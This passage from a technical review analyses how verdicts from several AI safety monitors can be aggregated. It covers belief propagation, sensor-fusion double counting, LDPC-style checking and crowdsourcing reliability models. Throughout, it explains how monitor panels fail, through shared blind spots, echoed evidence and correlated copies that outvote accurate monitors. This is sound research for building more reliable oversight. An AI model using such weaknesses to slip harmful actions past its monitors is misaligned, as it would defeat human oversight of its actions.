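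Damping also doesn't stop the three monitors that post their totals from growing ever more certain. Multiplying three equal totals triples the log-odds in every round. If each monitor averaged its old and new log-odds, the log-odds would still double in every round.

Murphy, Weiss and Jordan (1999), in *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference*, tested damping on several networks with loops, including a large one for medical diagnosis. Where the messages already settled, damping left the estimates unchanged. On the medical network, where the messages had oscillated, damping made oscillation much less likely, but several of the resulting estimates were badly wrong. Averaging the two values an estimate swung between also gave poor results, because the correct probability was usually not their midpoint.

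Damping also needs tuning. *Loop corrections for approximate inference* points out that too little damping may not stop the oscillation, that too much slows the exchange, and that nobody knows the best amount in advance.

Murphy and colleagues found that undamped messages gave surprisingly good estimates whenever they settled. This held even though their networks did not concentrate the probability on a single answer, which counts against Frey and MacKay's suggestion that such concentration might explain why turbo decoding works. Murphy and colleagues proposed using oscillation as a warning that the method doesn't suit a problem. But the absence of oscillation is only weak evidence that an estimate is accurate, since the messages in the three-deletion example settle on an estimate 16 points too high.

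Changing the final estimate requires changing the messages themselves, as Berrou and colleagues did by shrinking them in their turbo decoder. *Circular Belief Propagation for Approximate Probabilistic Inference* (Bouttier, Jardri and Denève, 2024) describes a method that learns corrections for each graph. Ordinary belief propagation subtracts the recipient's last message once from the sender's total log-odds. The new method subtracts a learned multiple of that message, and also scales the total to counter amplification around loops. In simulations with yes-or-no variables, its estimates were far more accurate than those of ordinary belief propagation. The corrections can be learned by comparing estimates with exact answers, which is feasible only for small or sparsely linked graphs, or by reducing redundancy between messages, which needs no exact answers.

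All these methods work on the graph that the designer has drawn, so they can't account for a shared cause the designer left out. If the designer of the three-monitor panel adds a variable for the blind spot, the graph gains loops, as it did with the features that set off both A and B. Belief propagation then settles at a 1.3% chance of harm, barely better than the 0.9% from ignoring the blind spot. Merging the blind-spot and harm variables into one gives the correct 11.8%, but to do this the designer must know that the blind spot exists and how often items fall into it.

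### Data incest

Engineers who combine data from several sensors have the same problem, which they call "data incest" or "rumour propagation". *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) gives two reasons sensors' estimates may overlap. The sensors may use the same model of how the target moves, or information may reach one sensor from another by several paths. Ignoring either kind of overlap eventually makes the whole network overconfident.

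*Avoiding Data Incest*, a tutorial for the tracking software Stone Soup, shows that one extra link can cause double counting. One sensor reports both to a main computer and to a second computer, which combines the data with another sensor's and sends the result to the main computer. The main computer therefore receives the first sensor's data twice. Similarly, monitor C could receive A's odds directly and then again as part of B's total. The extrinsic rule doesn't prevent this, because C has sent nothing that B could leave out. In the tutorial's simulation, the main computer reports less uncertainty with the extra link than without it, which could easily be mistaken for better performance.

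*Consistent Cooperative Localization*, by Bahr, Walter and Leonard, describes a case involving underwater vehicles, which cannot receive satellite positioning signals while submerged. Each vehicle estimates its position from its own speed and heading, so its error grows over time. Vehicles can help one another by broadcasting their position estimates and measuring the distances between them. But after one such update, the two vehicles' estimates are correlated, and a later broadcast can return a vehicle's own information to it.

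The researchers simulated three vehicles that took turns broadcasting and treated every broadcast as independent evidence. After 2,000 seconds, each vehicle was outside the region where its own estimate placed it with near certainty. The position errors had grown slowly throughout the run, but the stated margin of error had stayed constant.

In a second version, each vehicle kept several position estimates and recorded which vehicles had contributed to each. A receiving vehicle combined estimates only when this would not count any contribution twice. The true positions now fell well within the stated regions. The position errors were slightly larger because the vehicles used fewer of the measurements, so comparing errors alone would have favoured the version that counted evidence twice.

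To keep such records, a vehicle in this scheme may need an estimate for every possible set of contributors, a number that doubles with each vehicle added. Simpler records can become wrong when messages are lost. In *Nonlinear Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2022), two robots each keep a running estimate of the information they have in common. If a message goes missing, the sender counts it as shared although the recipient never received it, and the two records no longer match.

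If language-model monitors kept a record of sources, it could show that B's estimate already includes A's. That record would not have corrected the 0.9% figure from the monitors that shared a blind spot, because their three "safe" reports came from three different monitors.

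## Do message-passing methods work for language-model evaluators?

Two works from 2026 apply methods from error-correcting codes to language models. Both build on low-density parity-check codes, in which each parity rule covers only a few bits. Mehrabi and colleagues pass answer probabilities between real models. This raises accuracy on exam questions, although much of the gain may come from records of which models have been right before. In *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) work out mathematically when agents that check linked parts of a task can settle all of them, assuming no agent ever gives a wrong verdict.

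### Passing probabilities instead of text

In Mehrabi and colleagues' system, every model reads a multiple-choice question once. The prompt ends with "The answer is", and a program records the probability the model gives each answer letter as the next token. The model writes no reasoning. Message passing starts only if the models disagree.

Language models often put nearly all their probability on one answer, so messages from other models would hardly change their estimates. The program therefore softens the estimates first. It raises each probability to the power 1/T, with T above 1, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With T = 2, probabilities of 97% for one answer and 1% for each of three others become about 77% and 8%. After the last round, the program sharpens the estimates again with a T below 1.

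It then links every model to a set of checks. A check sends each model a weighted average of the other models' current estimates:

message from check f to model i = Σ w(f, j) × estimate of j / Σ w(f, j), over all models j except i

The checks differ only in their weights:

| Check | Gives another model more weight if |
|---|---|
| Margin | it clearly prefers one answer and has a good overall record |
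| Calibration | it has usually been right at its current level of confidence |
| Domain | it has a good record on the subject |
| Domain and relation | it also tends to be right when it agrees or disagrees with the recipient as it does now |
| Profile | its probabilities have a single clear peak and it has a good overall record |
| Dissent | it is on the other side of a split and has a good record |

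All six kinds of weight depend on past accuracy, so the system needs questions with known answers before it can start.

These checks pass on the models' estimates of a single unknown, the right answer, whereas a parity rule or the missing customer table relates several unknowns to one another. The proof that belief propagation is exact on graphs without loops therefore does not support this procedure.

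To protect the strongest model from anchor corruption, the program calculates how receptive each model should be to incoming messages. Let E be the odds that the model is right on this subject, judging by its record, and c the probability it gives to its favourite answer. Its receptiveness is

α(i) = 1 − (E(i) × c(i))^γ / Σ (E(j) × c(j))^γ, over all models j

where a larger γ concentrates trust on the leading model. Suppose three models have been right 80%, 60% and 50% of the time, and are now 90%, 80% and 60% confident. Their odds are 4, 1.5 and 1, and multiplying by confidence gives 3.6, 1.2 and 0.6. With γ = 1, their receptiveness is 0.33, 0.78 and 0.89, so the strongest model gives incoming messages a third of their full weight. Mehrabi and colleagues call α a damping factor, but it doesn't mix old messages with new ones as ordinary damping does. The values of α always add up to one less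 than the number of models, so the protection tends to weaken as the group grows. Ten equally trusted models would each have an α of 0.9.

Each round then updates every model's estimate of every answer:

new log estimate of i = first log estimate of i + α(i) × Σ log(message from f to i), over all active checks f

The program rescales the results so that each model's probabilities add up to 1. Every round starts again from the model's first estimate, so the program doesn't add that estimate repeatedly.

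Finally, the program takes a weighted average of the models' revised estimates. Each model's weight is the product of four numbers, raised to the power γ. These numbers measure how often the model has been right on the subject, on that subject when the models were split in a similar way, at its current confidence, and when it agreed or disagreed with each of the other models as it does now.

### Why the messages still echo

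The update only partly prevents echoes, although Mehrabi and colleagues write that it prevents them by strictly enforcing the extrinsic principle. A check leaves the recipient's estimate out of its average, but the other models contribute their full current estimates, which already include what the recipient sent them a round earlier. In a low-density parity-check decoder, by contrast, a bit sends each check only its own measurement and the messages from its other checks.

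The three reports on the branch deletion show how much this matters. A starts at 80%, B at 75% and C at 33%. Five of the six checks are active, because one model dissents and all three are more than 50% confident in their own verdict. For simplicity, suppose the models are equally trusted, so each α is 2/3. Suppose also that every check averages the other two models equally and that the program skips the softening.

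| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 75% | 33% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 88.0% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.7% |

If the reports are independent, the correct estimate is 85.7%. C was the only model that initially rated the deletion as harmless, but after one round it assigns the highest probability of harm. Softening with T = 2 barely delays the rise in the estimates, since A's still reaches 99.5% in the second round.

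Most of the excess comes from adding up five messages that all average the same two estimates. The five messages are identical in this example, although Mehrabi and colleagues describe each check as an independent measure of consistency. In practice the weights would differ, but the messages would still average the same estimates. The rest of the excess comes from the echo. With a single check, A would move to 81.7% in the first round and stay there if B and C kept sending their original estimates. Because they send revised ones, A rises to about 90%.

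Mehrabi and colleagues also prove a limit on how much of the strongest model's probability can shift between answers, which they say holds for any number of rounds. The limit is α multiplied by the sum, over the active checks, of the largest absolute logarithm in each check's message. But those logarithms can grow as the estimates become more extreme. The share of probability that shifts can never exceed 100% anyway, and with five checks and four possible answers, the limit falls below 100% only if α is less than about 0.14.

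This doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy on an exam, where only the top answer counts, but it would matter for a monitor with a fixed blocking threshold.

### How much of the gain comes from iteration?

Mehrabi and colleagues list six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including specialists in code, mathematics, medicine, finance and law, but report only three model calls per question. The tests were MMLU (57 school and university subjects), MMLU-Pro, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MedMCQA (medical entrance examinations).

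| Method | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 77.61% | 53.90% | 33.84% | 55.22% |
| Majority vote, before message passing | 73.51% | 51.02% | 37.26% | 57.47% |
| Majority vote, after message passing | 76.22% | 52.37% | 39.41% | 58.87% |
| Strongest model, before message passing | 77.31% | 52.30% | 40.61% | 59.23% |
| Strongest model, after message passing | 78.43% | 53.21% | 42.14% | 61.12% |
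| Final weighting | 79.80% | 55.36% | 43.64% | 62.83% |

The program chooses the "strongest model" for each question based on the models' records on the subject and overall. On GPQA, this choice scores 40.61% before any messages are exchanged, compared with 33.84% for the best fixed model. This difference is about two-thirds of the system's total gain on GPQA. On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, choosing a model for each question does slightly worse than always using the best one.

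Message passing raises the accuracy of the majority vote by 1.4 to 2.7 points and that of the strongest model by 0.9 to 1.9 points. Even these gains depend on labels, because past accuracy determines both the weights in the messages and how receptive each model is. A weak model that defers to one with a better record will vote more accurately, and a single round might be enough for that. The final weighting adds 3 to 4 points to the revised majority vote. On MMLU, the majority vote is still less accurate than the best single model after message passing, and exceeds it only after the final weighting.

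Mehrabi and colleagues do not report how well the final weighting performs when applied to the models' first estimates, with no rounds at all, and that comparison would settle the matter. They do report results for each check used alone. On MMLU, these range from 78.82% to 79.51%, while all the checks together score 79.71% in the same set of runs. The dissent check scores lowest and is inactive in two of the four kinds of disagreement, but it still comes within a point of the full system. This suggests that the final weighting accounts for most of the system's performance.

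Mehrabi and colleagues also do not describe a separate set of questions for measuring past accuracy. If they measured it on the test questions, the results would be too high, especially for GPQA, whose Diamond set has only 198 questions. A three-point gain there is about six questions. On MMLU they sampled 50 questions per subject, 2,850 in all, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.75 points. The best earlier multi-model system scored 79.18%, and the lead over it is 0.6 points, less than the standard error of either score.

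The gain in speed is much clearer. On MMLU-Pro, that earlier system, which exchanges text, made 11 calls and took 100 seconds per question, while the new one took 0.15 seconds. This is fast enough to check an agent's action before it runs. But adding models didn't help. A group of ten scored 41.82% on GPQA, below the original group's 43.64%.

Judging an action "harmful" or "harmless" is a multiple-choice question with two options, so the method could in principle combine monitors' verdicts. It would need their output probabilities and a labelled record for each kind of action, and it would lose whatever a monitor gains by reasoning before it answers. A more serious problem is that the method skips message passing when the monitors all agree, so the exchange cannot correct a mistake they all share. The records of how often a model is right when it agrees with another capture some overlap between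 pairs, but the program averages these figures and has no variable for a cause that several models share.

### Agents that check a proof

Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik start from a different kind of task, with many linked parts. Each part is either correct or not, and some agents judge single parts while others check whether a group of parts is consistent. Rounds of exchange can then bring in new evidence, as they do for turbo decoders, because working out whether one part is correct helps to work out whether the parts linked to it are.

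Their example is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers, n and m, is even:

1. Since n is even, n = 2k for some integer k.
2. Since m is even, m = 2j for some integer j.
3. Therefore n + m = 2k + 2j = 2(k + j + 1).
4. Since k + j + 1 is an integer, n + m is even.

Step 3 contains an error, since the bracket should be k + j. Each of the four step checkers judges one step and may abstain. Each of the three group checkers tests several steps, and a group passes only if every step in it is correct. The first group checker covers steps 1, 2 and 3, the second covers steps 2, 3 and 4, and the third covers steps 1 and 4.

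Suppose the checkers for steps 1 and 2 report that their steps are valid, and those for steps 3 and 4 abstain. The group of steps 1 and 4 passes, so step 4 must be valid. The group of steps 1, 2 and 3 fails, and since steps 1 and 2 are valid, the flaw must be in step 3. The group of steps 2, 3 and 4 times out, but the agents have already found the flaw.

Small changes break this reasoning in different ways:

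- If the check on steps 1, 2 and 3 also times out, no working check covers step 3, and it stays unresolved.
- If the checker for step 2 abstains as well, the failure of steps 1, 2 and 3 could be due to step 2 or step 3, so both stay unresolved.
- If the message about step 3 is lost on the way, for example because the recipient cannot read its format, one agent has found the flaw but the verdict on step 3 never changes.

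The remedies differ too. A timeout needs a more reliable check or a spare one, an ambiguous failure needs checks that cover different groups, and a lost message needs a better connection.

Agents learn more when a group of parts passes a check than when it fails. A pass resolves every part in the group, whereas a failure identifies the flawed part only if all the others are already known to be valid. Flawed parts, which a monitor most needs to identify, are therefore harder to resolve than correct ones. In one simulation, 70% of the parts were correct, each group check covered four parts, 20% of the single-part checkers abstained, and a few checks and messages also failed. After one round, the share of unresolved messages fell from 20% to 9.5% for correct parts but only to 14.9% for flawed parts, where it later levelled off at 12.9%.

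### Predicting how many parts stay unresolved

Following every message in a large network is impractical. Density evolution is a recursion that instead predicts the share of unresolved messages in each round from the share in the round before. Coding theorists developed it for cases such as the erasure channel, where each bit either arrives correctly or doesn't arrive.

*Iterative Decoding of Low-Density Parity Check Codes (A Survey)* derives the recursion for such a channel. Take a code in which each bit belongs to three parity rules and each rule covers six bits. Let ε be the share of bits that fail to arrive, and p the share of messages from bits to rules that are unresolved. A rule can work out a missing bit only if it knows the other five, which has probability (1 − p)⁵. When a bit reports to one rule, it can draw on its two other rules. Its message is unresolved only if the bit failed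 to arrive and neither of those rules can supply it:

new p = ε × (1 − (1 − p)⁵)²

In the first round p equals ε. Here is what the recursion gives when 42% or 44% of the bits are missing:

| Round | 42% missing | 44% missing |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.0% | 44.0% |
| 1 | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| 5 | 29.7% | 34.3% |
| 10 | 26.1% | 33.1% |
| 20 | 19.3% | 32.7% |
| 25 | 10.8% | 32.7% |
| 30 | 0.02% | 32.7% |

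With 42% of the bits missing, progress slows to about half a percentage point per round, then speeds up until almost nothing is unresolved. With 44% missing, progress stops permanently, and 28% of the bits remain unresolved after each bit uses all three of its rules for the final decision. *Tight bounds for LDPC and LDGM codes under MAP decoding* puts the threshold between the two outcomes at 42.94%. For some range above that threshold, passing messages between neighbours fails even though a decoder that considered all the rules together could still recover the bits.

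Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik extend the recursion to other kinds of check, and to checks and messages that can themselves fail. They show that the two kinds of failure can't be combined into a single noise level. In one calculation with parity checks, 40% of the parts lacked a direct verdict. Also losing 10% of the messages left 33.2% of the parts unresolved, while losing 10% of the checks' verdicts instead left 14.6%. Losing messages did more harm because a parity check over six parts needs five incoming messages and one outgoing message to get through. With 10% of messages lost, all six get through only 53% of the time, whereas with 10% of verdicts lost, a check still has its verdict 90% of the time.

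The prediction assumes a large, sparse network that is tree-like around most parts. In simulations near the threshold, the unresolved share varied between networks with a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points for 200 parts and 1.6 for 5,000. Short loops raised the unresolved share to as much as 4.7 times the prediction. An agent's log would be small and would probably contain many short loops, so the recursion would be a rough guide at best. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik tested it only on artificial networks, although they describe how it might apply to systems for writing proofs and code.

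### Stopping sets

In a particular network, a few parts can stay unresolved even when density evolution predicts success. *The Dynamic Phase Transition for Decoding Algorithms* explains that decoding on the erasure channel halts when every parity rule with any unknown bits has at least two. The remaining unknown bits form a stopping set. According to *On the Stopping Distance and the Stopping Redundancy of Codes*, Di, Proietti and colleagues showed that these sets completely determine which bits iterative decoding can recover on this channel.

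Steps 2 and 3 of the proof form a stopping set if both of their checkers abstain. Every group that includes one of these steps also includes the other. Even if no group check timed out, both groups would fail, and neither failure would show which step was wrong. Further rounds would only repeat the same messages.

An extra check can break the deadlock if it covers only one of the two steps. A test of steps 1 and 2 together would pass, which would clear step 2 and leave step 3 as the flaw. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove more generally that no small stopping set remains if the added checks always work and, for every small stopping set, at least one of them can settle a member. Where a designer adds checks to a monitoring system may therefore matter more than how many they add.

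### When a definite verdict is wrong

All these results assume that agents may abstain, time out or lose messages, but never report a false verdict. Echoes are therefore harmless, as they are whenever agents exchange only certainties. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik state that their theory does not cover confident errors or correlated failures.

A single confident error can make the agents blame the wrong step. Suppose the checker for step 3 misses the flaw there and reports that the step is valid, while the checker for step 2 abstains. Steps 1, 2 and 3 still fail as a group. Since steps 1 and 3 both count as valid, the agents conclude with certainty that the flaw is in step 2, which is sound. If the checker for step 2 had correctly reported that step as valid, the verdicts would contradict one another, and the theory has no rule for deciding which to doubt.

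The assumption is reasonable for a program that checks formal proofs but weaker for software tests, because faulty code can pass every test in a fixed set. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik recommend auditing a labelled sample and using the theory only if the share of definite verdicts that are wrong is negligible compared with the reliability the designer wants. Language-model monitors are far from meeting this condition, since Kohli's nine judges were wrong 9.1% of the time even when they were unanimous.

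Extending the analysis to such monitors would require allowing each verdict to be right, wrong or missing, and tracking the share of each from round to round. The theorem on stopping sets would no longer hold in its present form, because agents could also get stuck on a wrong answer. If the monitors reported probabilities, the recursion would have to track a distribution of estimates instead of the single number p.

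It would also have to model failures that occur together, which can do damage even when every definite verdict is correct. Suppose 40% of the bits in the parity example are missing on average. Density evolution predicts that message passing will recover them all, because 40% is below the threshold. But if a shared cause makes the rate 30% on half of the tasks and 50% on the other half, message passing recovers every bit on the easier tasks and leaves about 43% of the bits unresolved on the harder ones.

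Wrong verdicts with a shared cause are even harder to handle, because adding monitors doesn't necessarily help. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that when judges' votes all depend on one hidden factor as well as on the truth, a rule that treats the votes as independent can remain less accurate than the best rule, however many judges vote. In principle, with enough judges, a better rule could infer the hidden factor from the share voting "yes".

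*CARE* (2026), a method for combining judges' scores, explicitly models each score as the result of the answer's true quality and hidden factors that several judges share. After estimating how strongly each factor affects each judge, a program still has to determine which factor is quality and which is the shared bias.

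## Can the reliability of monitors be inferred from their agreement?

To weight a panel's monitors by reliability, we need to know how often each one is right, and measuring that requires logs with known answers. Such logs are scarce. Anthropic, for example, had only 52 real dangerous actions on which to measure its monitor's misses. But every panel produces a record of which monitors agreed on which logs. If the monitors err independently, one that often agrees with the others is probably accurate, so this record may be enough to set the weights. But weighting by agreement fails if monitors share errors, because it gives the most weight to the group that errs together.

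### The Dawid–Skene loop

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on patient records, where several clinicians may give different answers and nobody knows the true one. Wilson, Williams and colleagues (1980) reported an early medical use in *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments*. Ten anaesthetists used data on 200 patients to judge how fit each patient was for an operation. The researchers then estimated each patient's "true" category by maximum likelihood, which let them place every anaesthetist on a scale from optimism to pessimism.

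Dawid and Skene's full model gives each observer a separate error rate for every true answer. The simpler "one-coin" version gives monitor j a single reliability r(j), the probability that it is right on any log, harmful or harmless. A program starts with a guess about the answers, usually the share of monitors voting for each, and then repeats two steps:

1. Estimate each monitor's reliability. Each of its answers counts as right to the extent that the current estimates support it:

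r(j) = Σ P(the answer j gave on log i is right) / number of logs, over all logs i

2. Estimate each log's answer, by multiplying reliabilities as if the monitors were independent:

P(harmful) ∝ ∏ r(j) over monitors that flagged × ∏ (1 − r(j)) over monitors that passed

The formula for "harmless" swaps r(j) and 1 − r(j), and the program scales the two results so that they add up to 1. Statisticians call this procedure expectation maximisation, or EM. Dawid and Skene described it as "slow but sure".

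Suppose monitors A, B and C read the same ten logs. They all agree on three, B alone dissents on three, C alone on another three, and A alone on one. The upper part of the table gives the estimated probability that the majority is right, and the lower part gives the reliabilities on which that estimate is based.

| | Logs | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 3 | 100% | 91.7% | 90.3% |
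| B dissents | 3 | 66.7% | 73.3% | 75.6% |
| C dissents | 3 | 66.7% | 73.3% | 75.6% |
| A dissents | 1 | 66.7% | 59.3% | 49.3% |
| Reliability of A | | | 73.3% | 75.6% |
| Reliability of B and of C | | | 66.7% | 63.4% |

In round 1, A's reliability is (3 × 1 + 6 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3) / 10 = 73.3%, or odds of 2.75. The odds for B and C are 2 each. On the log where A disagrees with both, the odds that the majority is right are therefore 2 × 2 / 2.75 = 1.45, or 59.3%. By round 2, A outweighs B and C together, and the verdict on that log changes. This change is reasonable if the monitors' errors are independent. B and C disagree on six logs, so they must make at least six errors between them, while A agrees with one of them each time.

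If the loop keeps running, it pushes the estimate of A's reliability towards 100%, which ten logs are too few to justify. An estimate that reaches 0% or 100% also stays there, because the other monitors' reports can no longer change the verdict. A common remedy is to add a few imaginary right and wrong answers to every monitor's record.

The same reports would be just as probable if every answer in the table were reversed and each monitor were wrong exactly as often as the loop estimates it to be right. The method therefore has to assume that the monitors do better than chance on average. That assumption is usually safe for labelling images, but most of the models in *TASTE* were close to chance at judging safety research.

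### Results for independent workers

Most of the theory comes from crowdsourcing, where a company pays many people small sums to label images or text. Some workers guess, and the company usually cannot tell which. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Iterative Learning for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, designed a message-passing version of the loop. Let A(i, j) be +1 if worker j answers "yes" on task i and −1 if the answer is "no". Two kinds of message pass between tasks and workers:

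x(i → j) = Σ A(i, k) × y(k → i), over all workers k on task i except j

y(j → i) = Σ A(h, j) × x(h → j), over all tasks h done by j except i

The x messages carry the evidence for "yes" on a task, and the y messages measure how trustworthy a worker seems. Both are extrinsic. When A alone dissents, the Dawid–Skene loop grades A against an estimate that A's own report helped to form. Karger and colleagues leave that report out, so a worker's answer to a task doesn't affect the reliability the program uses to weigh that answer, unless the evidence returns through a longer loop.

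The quality of the crowd enters their result through one number:

q = average of (2p − 1)², where p is a worker's probability of being right

If one worker in ten is always right and the rest guess, q is 0.1. If errors are independent, the company needs a number of workers per task proportional to (1/q) × log(1/ε) to bring the error rate down to ε. In the worst case, even a method that knew every worker's reliability could reduce this number only by a constant factor.

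But the data have to be rich enough for the rounds to help. With l workers per task and r tasks per worker, the threshold is

(l − 1)(r − 1)q² > 1

Below this threshold, the error rate rose with every round in the simulations in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011), so it was best to stop after one round, which is essentially a majority vote. EM behaved similarly. For workers who are each right 60% of the time, q is 0.04, so crossing the threshold takes about 27 workers per task and 27 tasks per worker. The theorem also requires a very large number of tasks, assigned to workers at random, so that the graph linking workers to tasks looks like a tree around most tasks. A panel in which the same few monitors read every log doesn't meet this condition, because its graph has short loops everywhere.

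Liu, Peng and Ihler (2012), in *Variational Inference for Crowdsourcing*, explained how these methods are related. They drew a factor graph with tasks as variables and workers as checks, and ran ordinary belief propagation on it. The resulting algorithm depends on the prior assumption about the workers' reliability. Assuming that all workers are equally reliable and better than chance turns belief propagation into a majority vote, while assuming that each is either always right or always wrong, with equal probability, turns it into the algorithm of Karger and colleagues. Liu and colleagues recommend an assumption between these two that leans mildly towards competence, with an average reliability of two thirds. In their simulations, this assumption worked almost as well as the true distribution of abilities, and EM using it usually performed about as well as belief propagation.

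Their real data included 108 photographs of birds, which 39 workers had labelled as one of two similar species. Every one-coin method, which gives each worker a single reliability, did badly, probably because many workers recognised one species reliably but often mistook the other for it. Giving each worker a separate error rate for each species largely fixed the problem. A single reliability would also misrepresent a monitor that catches most harm but raises many false alarms.

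*Optimal Inference in Crowdsourced Classification via Belief Propagation* (Ok, Oh and colleagues, 2016) proves that under the one-coin model, no other method labels a larger share of tasks correctly than belief propagation when there are very many tasks and each has enough workers. With fewer workers per task, belief propagation still does at least as well as a majority vote or the algorithm of Karger and colleagues. It requires information about how reliability varies across the crowd, but not about which workers are reliable.

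Reliability estimates of this kind can work on real data. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) tests models that also allow some items to be harder than others. On all but one of its data sets, the abilities estimated without labels correlated closely with those estimated from the true answers. Item difficulty was harder to estimate.

### When a weak group confirms itself

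Now suppose that B and C are copies of one weak model. A is right on all ten logs. The copies are right on six and make the same mistake on the other four. The loop starts by giving the copies a two-thirds chance of being right on those four logs, since they have two of the three votes. In round 2 it estimates the copies' reliability at 97%, when it is really 60%, and A's at 62%, when it is really 100%. Extra rounds make this worse, because each new estimate of the answers relies more on the copies and then raises their estimated reliability again.

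*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) found the same failure in real language models. The study used 13 question-answering agents built on five base models. Six agents ran on Llama 3.2, some with personas such as "skeptic" or "expert", and four ran on Qwen 2.5. Mistral, Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2 had one agent each. On 160 questions from MMLU, the Llama agents were right 43% to 49% of the time and the Qwen agents 76% to 83%, so the largest group was also the weakest.

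A majority vote was right 62.4% of the time, but a version of the one-coin loop lowered accuracy to 51.3% after 18 rounds. The Dawid–Skene method's answers matched the most common answer among the six Llama agents on 98.8% of the questions, although that answer was right only 47% of the time. The method also tended to rank less accurate agents as more reliable. Its reliability estimates had a rank correlation of −0.62 with true accuracy, where +1 is a perfect ranking and −1 a complete reversal.

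The dependence caused the failure, since the same program worked well when Berti-Equille simulated 13 independent agents. In that simulation, the Dawid–Skene method was right 99.2% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a majority vote.

### Counting a group as one vote

Berti-Equille's remedy, called BP-TD, gives each agent a weight w(a) that shrinks with the size of its dependence group, the set of agents likely to err together. The simplest weight is 1 divided by the number of agents on the same base model, so each Llama agent gets 1/6 and each Qwen agent 1/4. The program then estimates each possible answer v to a question from

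log estimate of v = Σ w(a) × log(probability of a's answer if v is right) + constant

That probability is r(a) if agent a chose v. Otherwise it is (1 − r(a)) / (K − 1), where K is the number of options, because the model assumes that an agent that errs picks a wrong option at random. Multiplying the logarithm of a probability by 1/6 is the same as raising the probability to the power 1/6, so six identical agents with this weight together contribute as much evidence as one.

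In the example with two copies, B and C would get half a vote each and tie with A on the four disputed logs. The weights stop the copies from winning automatically, but determining which side is right requires more monitors from outside the group.

BP-TD uses mean-field inference rather than belief propagation, despite its name. Mean-field inference approximates the joint probability by treating the answers and the reliabilities as if they were independent. The updates still travel between agents and questions, but they are not extrinsic, because the reliability that the program uses to weigh an agent's answer to a question already includes a contribution from that answer.

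The program can group agents by base model if it has a list of which model each agent runs on. Otherwise, it can group agents that give the same answer much more often than they differ, whether or not the answer is right. On MMLU, a fixed agreement threshold grouped the agents exactly by base model.

Accurate agents also agree, so agreement alone does not show that agents are dependent. Looking for shared mistakes does not solve this problem when the dependent group is in the majority. Without labels, the program can identify a mistake only by comparing an answer with its own current estimate of the truth, and the majority's answers determine that estimate. The group's members then appear to make no mistakes, so the program finds nothing to discount.

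Berti-Equille tested this on ARC, a set of school science questions, by adding artificial agents that all gave the same wrong answer. Weights based on the base model kept accuracy at about 86%, no matter how many agents were added. When the added agents hid their common origin, weights based on raw agreement still gave about 72% accuracy, while weights based on apparent shared mistakes gave about 46%.

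### Where the gain comes from

The table gives accuracy on the four benchmarks, with weights derived from the base model. SciQ contains easy science questions, and TruthfulQA uses popular misconceptions as wrong answers. The last row shows the accuracy of a single agent, picked using the correct answers to half of the questions and tested on the other half.

| Method | MMLU | SciQ | TruthfulQA | ARC |
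|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 62.4% | 96.9% | 65.0% | 84.7% |
| Repeated rounds, no weights | 51.3% | 96.9% | 56.6% | 84.9% |
| Weights, one round | 71.7% | 97.6% | 59.9% | 87.7% |
| Weights, repeated rounds | 71.6% | 97.6% | 58.6% | 87.9% |
| Best single agent, chosen with labels | 82.3% | 97.6% | 80.1% | 90.5% |

With the weights, accuracy on MMLU is nine points higher than with a majority vote. MMLU is the only benchmark on which any aggregation rule was significantly better than a majority vote. Almost all of the gain comes from the weights. In the first round the program assumes that all agents are equally reliable, so it takes a weighted vote, and later rounds change accuracy by about a point at most on any benchmark. When Berti-Equille used labels to tune the agreement threshold, further rounds raised MMLU accuracy from 71.5% to 75.1%, but the increase was not statistically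 significant.

The rounds produce estimates of each agent's reliability. With weights based on agreement, these estimates had a rank correlation of +0.94 with true accuracy on MMLU, which would help someone decide which agents to keep. On SciQ and TruthfulQA, the estimates were too unstable to rank the agents.

The advantage shrinks on larger samples but does not disappear. On 10,000 MMLU questions, weighting by base model was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 67.4% for a majority vote. The rank correlation fell to 0.68, partly because the agents in that run were closer in accuracy.

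How the program handles a group also matters. Berti-Equille compared the fractional votes with a rule that first takes a majority within each group and then gives the group one whole vote. With the same groups, the fractional votes were right 71.6% of the time on MMLU and the whole votes 67.2%. Fractional votes preserve disagreement within a group, such as a four-to-two split among six members, which a single group vote hides.

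### When discounting throws away good votes

The same discount lowers accuracy when the largest group is the most accurate. Berti-Equille formed 713 smaller panels from the 13 agents and tested each on all four benchmarks. Among randomly drawn panels on MMLU, discounting beat a majority vote in 98% of those where the largest group was not the most accurate, with a median gain of ten points. It lost in 84% of those where the largest group was the most accurate, with a median loss of three points. Results on ARC were similar, but on TruthfulQA discounting usually lost in both cases.

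The agents' accuracies may explain why TruthfulQA is different. The Gemma agent was right on only 44% of those questions, but it had a full vote because it was the only agent on its base model. The four Qwen agents, which were right 74% to 81% of the time, shared one vote. Counting groups equally is a good rule only if the groups are about equally accurate or the smaller ones are more accurate.

Another experiment added noisy copies of the strongest agent to the full panel. With ten copies, the accuracy of a majority vote on MMLU rose from 61.2% to 80.8%, and repeated rounds without weights reached 82.5%. Discounting by base model stayed at 71% to 72% because it made all the copies share one vote. The discount is the same whether a large group agrees because it is right or because it is repeating a mistake.

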